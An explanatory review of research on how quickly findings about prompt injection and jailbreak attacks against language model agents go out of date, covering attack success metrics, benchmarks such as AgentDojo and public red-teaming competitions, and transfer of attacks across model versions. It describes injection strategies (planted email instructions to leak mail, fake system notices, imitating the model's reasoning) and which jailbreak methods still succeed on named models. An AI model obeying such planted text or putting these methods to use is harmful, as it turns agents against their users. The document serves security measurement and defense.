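# How quickly security findings about language model agents go out of date

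## What does it mean for a security finding to go out of date?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading outside content to carry out a user's task. People use agents to write code, browse the web and handle email. Anyone can send an email or put up a web page, so an attacker can place text where someone else's agent will read it. Researchers publish attacks that exploit this, defenses against them, and benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) for measuring both.

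Each of these results comes from particular models, a particular attacker and a particular month. Developers release new models several times a year and attackers get better tools, so a result that was correct when published can be misleading a year later. A finding goes out of date when it no longer supports the conclusion that readers draw from it about the systems in use now, even if it is still accurate about the models that were tested.

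### An email assistant and two ways to attack it

An agent's harness is the software around the model: its tools, its filters, and the system prompt that holds the operator's standing instructions. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the unread mail. The harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to fetch the unread messages. The harness runs the call and adds the messages to the model's input. The model then calls another tool or writes its final answer. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. It treats the user and the harness as trusted, but not anything a tool returns, because an adversary may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

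Now suppose one of the unread messages contains a line telling the assistant to send recent correspondence to an outside address. If the assistant does so, that is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent acts against its user. Anthropic gives almost the same example in the system card, or test report, that it published with Claude Opus 5. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a PDF that gets an email assistant to delete the user's messages. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "agent hijacking" or "indirect prompt injection".

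In a jailbreak, the attacker is the assistant's user, so no hostile email is needed. The user asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as a convincing fraud letter, perhaps by presenting it as a prop for a play. The attack succeeds when the developer's safety training fails, and the people at risk are usually third parties.

The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote a post to distinguish the two because people often confuse them, but there is still no agreed boundary. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) defines an injection as an attack in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. By that definition, someone who persuades a support bot to reveal its confidential system prompt has carried out an injection, even though no third party was involved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti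 and Tramèr, 2026) calls this case direct prompt injection. Two surveys of prompt injections can therefore count different things.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal. The attack resistance rate (ARR) is 100% minus the ASR. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a "case" is normally a goal, not an attempt. An attacker who achieves a goal once in fifty tries may therefore score a full success. Anthropic reports success rates by attempt and by scenario for its coding tests, in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

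The result therefore depends on the attack budget, which is the number of queries, computing power or working time that an attacker may spend on a target. Kurakin and colleagues include the budget in their measure, ARR@k, the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeds. Against their strongest attacker, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ARR@150 of 87%, so the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries.

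If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, about 63% in a hundred, and 98% in 392. The number 392 comes from a jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The study drew 392 responses per prompt for its own method and one for the rival method, then compared the resulting rates, 89% and 31%, as though they measured the same thing.

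Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, where the agent operates a graphical screen, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded, again with 200 attempts per scenario. At that rate, the formula gives each scenario a 66% chance of being broken, so about nine of the 14 would be expected to break. Only one did, so all of the roughly 15 successful attempts must have been in that scenario.

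But p varies from case to case. Suppose half the cases have p = 2% and the other half cannot be broken. The average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts break 43% of the cases instead of 63%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of unbroken cases after N attempts shrinks roughly as C · N^(−α), far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. C and α must be fitted separately for each combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests.

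The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security firm Gray Swan found attackers got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

Attempts can also be near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that made a hundred attempts at each harmful request using the same text, on a target with its randomness set to zero, so the hundred amounted to little more than one attempt. Repetition helps an attacker more if they learn from failures, because later attempts are then better than earlier ones. Anthropic notes that outside the laboratory, repeated attempts also raise the chance that somebody notices.

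### What a test is made of

A static attack is a text or template that does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises based on the target's defense or responses. Static tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, and the early agent benchmarks relied on them. One of these benchmarks was AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with ready-made attack texts. A low attack success rate (ASR) on a static test shows resistance to what Ma and colleagues call a "frozen" attack.

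An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for. Anthropic's coding figures for Opus 5 are an example, because they come from an attacker that had been optimized on earlier models. The attacker is part of Gray Swan's automated tool for red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. An attacker optimized on Opus 5 itself might well succeed more than 0.56% of the time.

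A person, a rule or another model also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and the judge's errors affect the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems on which half of all attempts truly succeed. A judge with 80% accuracy on each can still produce an ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it misses more successes on the first and counts more failures as successes on the second.

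A benchmark is saturated when nearly every current model gets the best possible score, so its scores no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark for this reason, after several Claude releases scored at or near the maximum.

### Three kinds of finding

Most published results on agent security are statements of one of three kinds: an attack works, a defense works, or a benchmark gives a certain score or ranking. The three kinds go out of date in different ways.

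One verified success is enough to show that an attack works on a particular model in a particular setup. The finding stays true of that combination for as long as anyone runs it. It goes out of date when the developer patches the system or users move to a newer one.

The claim that a defense holds is much broader, because it covers attackers who have not tried yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing can never prove a defense robust, because testers can at most try hard to break it and fail. Willison (2026) made the same point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, which did not guarantee that it would withstand a more sophisticated approach. A finding of this kind can suddenly go out of date even if the model and the defense stay the same. On one model in Ma and colleagues' tests, for example, the PIGuard filter stopped every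 static attack but let through 28% of adaptive ones.

A benchmark score can stop being useful even if nobody made a mistake. The benchmark may saturate, or its ranking may have held only at one budget, such as a single attempt per request. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method that makes small random changes to the prompt was behind after one attempt per request but ahead by the fifteenth. The one-attempt results would therefore mislead a defender who expects persistent attackers.

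### The conditions attached to a finding

Each of these findings applies to a particular model version, defense, harness, judge, attacker, budget and date, but headlines tend to give only the model's name and the percentage. The comparisons below change one condition while holding the others roughly fixed. The row on judges comes from *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark that scores the same runs twice, once with a language model and once with fixed rules.

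| Condition | What changed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5, same collection of attacks, 15 attempts (Anthropic) | 5.5% → 2.0% |
| Defense | Opus 4.8 in a browser, no safeguards → filters on incoming data and outgoing actions (Anthropic) | 31.5% → 0.08% of attempts |
| Harness | Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, extended thinking on → off (Anthropic) | 7.03% → 17.44% of attempts |
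| Judge | Language model → fixed rules (*INFUSE*) | 19.6% → 15.4% |
| Attacker | Gemini 3.8 Flash → Gemini 4 Argon, both against Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries (Kurakin and colleagues) | 0% → 13% |
| Budget | 150 queries → up to 320, Gemini 4 Argon against itself (Kurakin and colleagues) | 13% → 34% |

The result of even a well-controlled comparison may not hold in another setting. Turning off extended thinking more than doubled Opus 4.8's failure rate on coding tasks but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser tests.

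The date has no separate row because it is a proxy for conditions the other entries don't record. For example, a provider can change the filters behind a hosted model without changing the model's name, and Anthropic says only that its rivals' public endpoints may or may not include extra safeguards. The attack methods people knew about also depend on the date.

Outside such controlled tests, several conditions usually change together. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed in 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with a published 30.7% on the older GPT-4o-mini. Newer models probably resist these attacks better, but the older figure comes from a different setup, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

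### Text, method and weakness

An attack can stop working because its exact text fails, because the method that produces such texts fails, or because the weakness that the method exploits is gone. An invented example shows how different these outcomes can be.

Suppose a prankster wants email assistants to end every summary with the word "marmalade". The prankster sends an email with a line that imitates an automatic notice from a calendar program and asks for the word. This works on Model 1. The developer then collects similar notices and trains Model 2 to ignore them, so the old email has no effect. A researcher who replays it records an ASR of 0% and may well report that the attack no longer works.

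But the line came from a broader method of imitating the output of any office program the assistant handles. The same method can produce a fake printer message. Model 2's training included nothing like it, so "marmalade" reappears. The developer could then train Model 3 against imitation notices of every kind, which would stop the method from working. Even then, the model might still treat text as an instruction because of how it looks, regardless of where it came from. Another method, such as copying the user's writing style, could exploit that same weakness.

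Replaying old attack texts therefore tests only whether those texts still work. To learn whether the method still works, somebody has to run it afresh against the new model. The weakness is hardest to rule out, because the failure of every known method is evidence that it is gone but not proof. Whether the weakness remains matters less with a system-level defense (code outside the model that restricts what an agent may do or where data may flow). For example, an assistant that cannot send email cannot leak the inbox by email, even if an attack succeeds in manipulating the model.

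Some evidence suggests that attack texts are this brittle. Willison summarizes experiments on what the researchers call role confusion, in which a model misidentifies the speaker of a text. The researchers reworded attacks to look less like the format the model associates with a given speaker. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, even though their meaning was the same to a human reader and the model was still prone to role confusion.

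There is less evidence across model versions. *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated jailbreak tool, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often succeeded on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes. This is consistent with the original attack texts no longer working while the underlying weakness remains, but the observation is informal, and the experiments did not systematically count how often it happened.

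## Do published jailbreaks still work on newer models?

A few published jailbreaks still succeed most of the time on several recent models, although the average success rate across many attacks is far lower on those models than on the models of 2023 and 2024.

The attack success rates in the original papers can't show whether jailbreaks still work on newer models, because each paper uses its own target models, test requests and judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such figures comparable. Its conference slides give the attacks QueryAttack and Past Tense as an example. The QueryAttack paper reports a success rate of 82.2% on GPT-4, using requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The Past Tense paper reports 88.0% on GPT-4o, using a different list. These two rates don't show which attack is stronger or which model is weaker.

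### Rebuilding thirty attacks

Fang and colleagues used language model agents to rebuild 30 jailbreaks as programs that run in one shared harness. For each attack, one agent read the paper and wrote a plan, a second turned the plan into code, and a third compared the code with the plan and sent back corrections. Rebuilding an attack took 28 minutes on average. The agents could also read the original code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

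An old attack can fail on a new model because somebody rebuilt it badly. To check for this, the team first ran each rebuilt attack under the conditions of its original paper, matching the target model, requests and success criterion as far as possible. The rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones on average, but individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points, so a difference of five or six points between an old paper's figure and a later rerun may not reflect a real change in how well the attack works.

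The procedure was also slightly biased toward higher scores. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the result in its paper, a more thorough agent tried to repair it, but no similar step corrected attacks that scored too high. Six attacks went through this repair step, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the mean over all 30 attacks would have been about 1.5 points below the published figures, which is still close.

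Nearly all of these original settings used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the close match also shows that most of the attacks still worked on the models researchers had first reported them for.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt each of five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The original papers report a mean attack success rate of 77.0% for the five. The versions built from the papers alone reached 66.5%, and the versions built with the code reached 86.3%. Someone who had only the papers would have measured a drop of more than ten points even though the target model had not changed.

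The difference was about five points for two of the attacks but 48.6 points for GTA, an elaborate multi-turn attack. Papers on attacks like this tend to leave out default values, retry rules and the exact format of prompts. In a separate test, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46% when a weaker language model wrote the plan. A report that an old attack has stopped working is therefore convincing only if the same program also succeeded on the attack's original target.

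### The average and the worst case

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. Each attack used the settings and budget from its original paper. The programs write new prompts for each request, and six revise them based on the target's replies. The study therefore tests methods, not just old prompts, although some methods do little more than fill in a template.

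| Model | Release | Mean ASR over 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | March 2023 | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | April 2025 | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 29.5% |

The remaining five models were GPT-4, two Claude Sonnet models and two small Llama models.

All 30 attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5-Turbo at least half of the time. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never succeeded, but two variants of JailCon succeeded 94% and 90% of the time, and AIR 78%. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, had the lowest average success rate of any model, at 9.1%. Half of the attacks never succeeded on it, and only five reached 20%. Two of those five, Mousetrap at 82% and RTS at 51%, account for nearly half of the average.

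For someone choosing a model, the average and the highest rate answer different questions. Let a₁ to a₃₀ be the success rates of the 30 attacks on one model. The average describes an attacker who picks one of the 30 at random. A more realistic attacker tries one after another until something works. The share U of requests on which at least one attack succeeds must be at least as large as the highest single rate:

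max(a₁, …, a₃₀) ≤ U ≤ 100%

U is therefore at least 82% for GPT-OSS-120B, although the average is 9.1%, and at least 94% for GPT-5.1. Chance can raise the highest of 30 measured rates by a few points, but not from 9% to 82%. These figures assume that the attacker can run every attack and recognize a success before the provider closes their account.

The average also depends on which attacks are on the list. If Fang and colleagues had added 30 more attacks that all fail on GPT-OSS-120B, the model's average would have halved to 4.6%, while Mousetrap's success rate would have stayed the same. Their list leaves out attacks that need access to a model's internals and attacks that use images. The attacks it includes were usually published because they worked well on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which accounts for part of the high averages on those two models. But Qwen3-14B, a later model from a different developer,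 was almost as easy to jailbreak.

Averages over groups of attacks can mislead in the same way. Fang and colleagues report that on GPT-5.1, attacks that try many independent variations beat attacks that learn from the target's replies, by 50.9% to 26.8%, while on GPT-4 the order is reversed. According to their slides, the first group has only five attacks, and two are variants of JailCon. The other three average 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly less than the attacks that learn from replies, so the apparent change between model generations is due to JailCon.

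### Which of the successful attacks are old?

The JailCon paper appeared at a conference in December 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Its 94% result shows that a new attack worked on a new model, so a high worst case on a newer model does not necessarily mean that an old attack still works.

AIR is better evidence than Mousetrap that published jailbreaks still work on newer models. AIR appeared online in October 2024, about a year before GPT-5.1 came out, and still succeeded against that model 78% of the time. Mousetrap was in the proceedings of a July 2025 conference, the month before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, which left little time for a specific fix.

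Two of the attacks that never succeeded on GPT-5.1, DeepInception and TAP, date from 2023. Older jailbreaks may fail more often on new models because developers study published research, or because attack methods improved between 2023 and 2025. But age does not explain every failure, since AIM, which dates from 2025 and is newer than AIR, never succeeded on GPT-5.1 either.

### Successive models from the same developer

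Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences between developers. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models from Meta and eight GPT models from OpenAI. They started from 60 harmful questions and counted a reply as a success only if it reflected the question's intent and gave a complete answer. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a family.

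Huang and colleagues' tests may understate how well old attacks work on newer models. When a method needed a target or helper model to write its prompts, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, then gave the finished prompts to the other models. A prompt tuned on Llama 2 may fail on a later Llama even if the same method would still work when rerun on the newer model. The decline they found is therefore good evidence about saved prompts but weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

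They also found that larger models can be easier to jailbreak than smaller ones. A complex jailbreak may ask the model to decode a text, fill in a program or keep track of a story over several steps. A small model may fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful, because it loses the thread. The success rate is a product of two factors:

ASR = P(no refusal) × P(complete answer, given no refusal)

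Suppose a small model fails to refuse 60% of the attacks but gives a complete answer in only 30% of those cases. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 18%. A larger model with better safety training might refuse more often, letting only 40% of the attacks through, but answer completely in 90% of those cases. Its ASR would be 36%, twice the small model's.

The second factor can be small. Huang and colleagues had people label 330 replies from GPT-4o-mini that contained no refusal phrase, and only about 22% were complete answers to the harmful question. Greater capability in newer models could therefore cancel part of the benefit of better safety training. Huang and colleagues suggest as an explanation that small models fail to follow complex prompts, but they did not measure the two factors separately for each of the 12 models.

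In *Evolving Security in LLMs*, Wei, Shang and Bai (2026) ran four published attacks on ten models, with 500 prompts per attack and no added defenses. They found that newer versions were not consistently safer. The table pairs older and newer models of similar size, or successive models where the developer doesn't disclose the size. The last column is the plain average of the four attacks.

| Older → newer model | CipherChat | GPTFuzz | Jailbroken | ReNeLLM | Average |
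|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B → Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 57% | 16% → 89% | 12% → 28% | 52% → 77% | 39% → 63% |
| Llama-2-70B → Llama-3.1-70B | 1% → 56% | 35% → 41% | 15% → 30% | 61% → 75% | 28% → 51% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 → v0.3 | 51% → 71% | 88% → 97% | 47% → 42% | 81% → 87% | 67% → 74% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo → GPT-4-Turbo | 83% → 71% | 39% → 44% | 30% → 15% | 95% → 52% | 62% → 46% |

The GPT pair was the only one in which the newer model resisted the attacks better on average, and even there GPTFuzz succeeded slightly more often on the newer model. In both Llama pairs, the newer model did much worse. Wei and colleagues write that Llama 2 was safer than Llama 3.1 on all four attacks, but in their figures CipherChat, which puts the request into a cipher, succeeded more often on the small Llama 2 than on its successor.

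There may be a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Training a model to refuse less often, because users complain about needless refusals, may also make it easier to jailbreak. The results on model size are mixed. Three of the four attacks worked better on the 70B version of Llama 2 than on the 7B version, but the success rate of the fourth, CipherChat, fell from 77% on the small model to 1% on the large one.

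Llama models get safer in one study and less safe in the other, but the studies used different attacks and different standards of success. Wei and colleagues counted any reply that their judge considered unsafe as a success, while Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. Huang and colleagues also wrote some of their prompts with Llama 2's help, which would make that model look worse than its successors. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most.

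Wei and colleagues also tested only older models. The newest of the ten date from mid-2024, before the steep drop between GPT-4o and the later OpenAI models in Fang and colleagues' results. Their findings disprove the rule that a newer version is always safer, but provide little evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

### Are newer models safer because they are newer?

Age alone doesn't explain how hard a model is to jailbreak, because models released at about the same time can differ widely. Qwen3-14B came out only four months before GPT-OSS-120B, but its average attack success rate was almost eight times as high. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-OSS-120B, and its average attack success rate was more than three times as high.

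The research nonprofit FAR.AI found an even wider spread when it tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It split known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking.

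Finding an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

All four were leading models in July 2026 and faced the same attacks. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories, so published techniques were still useful against two of the four models, at least in new combinations. The results for the other two are a lower limit on what a cheap, automated attacker can find. FAR.AI notes that for some models, an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

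Developers' effort probably explains much of the difference. Xander Davies has led tests of safeguards with most of the leading AI companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, he says models have become harder to jailbreak because companies invested in safeguards, not because the models became more capable. His evidence is that the same model can be much harder to break on biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their work, than on other harmful requests. An average over AdvBench, which mixes many kinds of harmful request, can therefore miss progress in the few areas that developers consider most dangerous. Even so, Davies reports that his team had found a jailbreak for every frontier model it tested.

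A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models and found that turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 45 percentage points. The model and the attacks were otherwise the same. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo does not, so comparing them by age also compares a model that reasons with one that doesn't.

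A newer model that resists an old single-message jailbreak may still be vulnerable when the attacker can continue the conversation. In the same tests, single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, but the rate was 24.7% when the attacker could send further messages. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.1% to 73.4%.

### Have developers trained on the published attacks?

Developers can train a new model to refuse the prompts that a published method produces, and AdvBench itself has been public since 2023. If they have done this, a low score on old attacks would be weak evidence of how the model handles attacks that the developer hasn't seen, like the fake printer message in the "marmalade" example.

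Some jailbreaks rarely work even on models released before the attacks were published. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, and anyone who downloaded them still has the same model. Fang and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2% on GPT-OSS-120B for EquaCode, an attack published in December 2025. One variant of JailCon, another attack from late 2025, reached 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B.

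OpenAI can't have trained the model on papers that hadn't been published yet. It may have trained the model on similar attacks, but then that training carried over to new ones. So at least some of the model's resistance is general, though it is uneven, since the model had an 82% failure rate against Mousetrap.

There is less evidence for more recent models. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that its own attack was much weaker when retested on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosure. Four older attacks scored 0% on a set of 50 AdvBench requests, two of them because filters around the model blocked them. He and Li had been working with developers on countermeasures, so the weaker result for their own attack may reflect a specific fix. For the two blocked attacks, the test shows that the service as a whole was protected, but not how the model would have responded without the filters.

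A score of 0% on 50 requests also doesn't rule out occasional success. An attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would still fail on all 50 about one time in twenty, since (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The rate may also be higher on other requests. He and Li tested an older attack called PAIR on the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and measured a success rate of 0% on the same 50 requests, but 30% on a different set of 80.

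## Do published prompt injections still work on newer agents?

Published prompt injections mostly fail on the newest leading models. The fixed attacks in 2024 benchmarks had largely stopped working on leading models by the second half of 2025. Attacks written by hand for a later public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on the most resistant models. Some old attacks still work on smaller models. A leading model's low score on old attacks could mean that it no longer has the weakness behind them, or only that it has learned to recognize them.

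### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024, and it became the most popular of the early benchmarks. Each test case has a user task, a set of simulated tools, an instruction planted in a tool's output, and a program that checks what the agent did.

In a typical banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The agent calls a tool to read the file, which also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. When the agent has finished, the program checks the simulated bank account for a transfer to the attacker. If there is one, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent told the user. The program also checks whether the agent paid the bill, because an agent that did nothing would resist every injection.

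AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with attacker goals to get 629 test cases. The planted text is usually a template with the attacker's goal filled in, so every model gets nearly the same words. This makes models easy to compare, but it also lets developers read the attacks before they train the next model.

InjecAgent, also from 2024, tests similar tool-calling agents and sorts its attacks by type of harm. WASP, from 2025, tests agents that navigate websites. All three are static benchmarks in their original form.

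### The fixed attacks stop working

Kurakin and colleagues write that by mid-2025 these fixed attacks no longer worked on the frontier models released around that time. Elsewhere in the report they say the three benchmarks became saturated in the fall of 2025, so the date when the attacks stopped working is approximate.

The *AutoPI* results for AgentDojo's fixed attacks fit this account, although the attacks still sometimes succeeded on two 2026 models, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Haiku 5.5. "Saturated" describes the strongest models, so an operator who runs an agent on a cheaper one can't assume the 2024 attacks are harmless.

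An attack that could rewrite its text did much better in the same period than fixed texts, whose success rates were dropping toward zero on the leading models. Google DeepMind tested its models with TAP, which writes candidate injections, tries them on the target, discards the failures and refines the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, TAP's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on the next generation, Gemini 2.5.

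Few other reruns of this kind exist. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to compare their own adaptive attacks with earlier ones, but could reproduce almost none because most researchers had not released their code or attacker models. The one exception was an attack from Prompt Siren, an open-source toolkit from Meta, which succeeded in only two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's protections outside the model were switched on during that test, so it is unclear how much of the resistance came from the model itself.

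### Two public competitions

People can often find injections that a template misses. The security firm Gray Swan has run two large competitions in which members of the public attacked agents for prize money.

In the 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Zou, one of the organizers, said in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that participants broke every agent. Possible violations included posting passwords on social media and erasing a user's home directory. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

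Gray Swan turned successful attacks from this competition into the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic later dropped as saturated. The attacks had broken every agent in 2025, but this fixed set no longer challenged newer Claude models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a graphical interface. After the organizers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes.

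Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with a marked gap in an email, file or web page where the participant could insert text. In one, the agent was checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In that scenario, as in nearly all of the Arena's scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user, which is an unusual requirement. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as concealment. An attack that moved the money but led the agent to mention the transfer would usually count as a failure in the Arena and as a success in AgentDojo.

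Dziemian and colleagues also calculate the Arena's success rates in an unusual way, dividing by all attempts rather than only those submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The overall ASR is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

| Model | ASR in the competition | ASR of saved Arena attacks |
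|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not included | 16% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate of the 13 models in the competition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came close, at 1.0% and 1.3%. Opus 4.5's roughly 60 failures still occurred in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

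Participants kept finding successful attacks until the end, and for every model the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A more skilled attacker could still exceed these rates.

Researchers had already discussed two of the most successful strategies for years. Telling the agent to stop thinking critically worked in 4.1% of attempts, and promising rewards or threatening punishment worked in 4.0%. A published method could therefore still work on models from late 2025 if someone wrote new text for it. The most successful strategy, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, but most of the models ran with thinking turned off, which may have made it more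 effective.

### Which attacks work on other models?

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them, unchanged, against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already succeeded at least once.

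An attack was much more likely to work on other models if it had broken a resistant one. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that break resistant models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on less resistant models.

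Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

In the replays, many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had originally worked on. Attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked on it again at least half of the time, but not always. If a saved attack fails once on a newer model, that may therefore be chance. A fair measure of decline compares the attacks' success rate on the newer model with their success rate when rerun on the old one, not with 100%.

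### Are more capable models harder to hijack?

More capable models were only slightly more resistant to prompt injection, if at all. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

Thirteen models were too few for the test to reliably detect a moderate relationship. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with anything from a strong benefit of capability to a slight harm.

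Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to prompt injection more than its general capability does, and they note that the 2025 competition's results suggested the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model with better science or coding scores will also resist injections better.

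### What became of the Arena's attacks

The saved attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 16% of cases, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model because the collection includes attacks that participants developed on it. But Dziemian and colleagues took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those succeeded again, about 36% of the rest also succeeded against it, so most of the improvement is real.

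Citing Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Kurakin and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that attacks transferred from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* (2026), an article by Future AGI, which sells filters for AI systems, gives Google's launch figure for Gemini 4 Argon as 0.7% across 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

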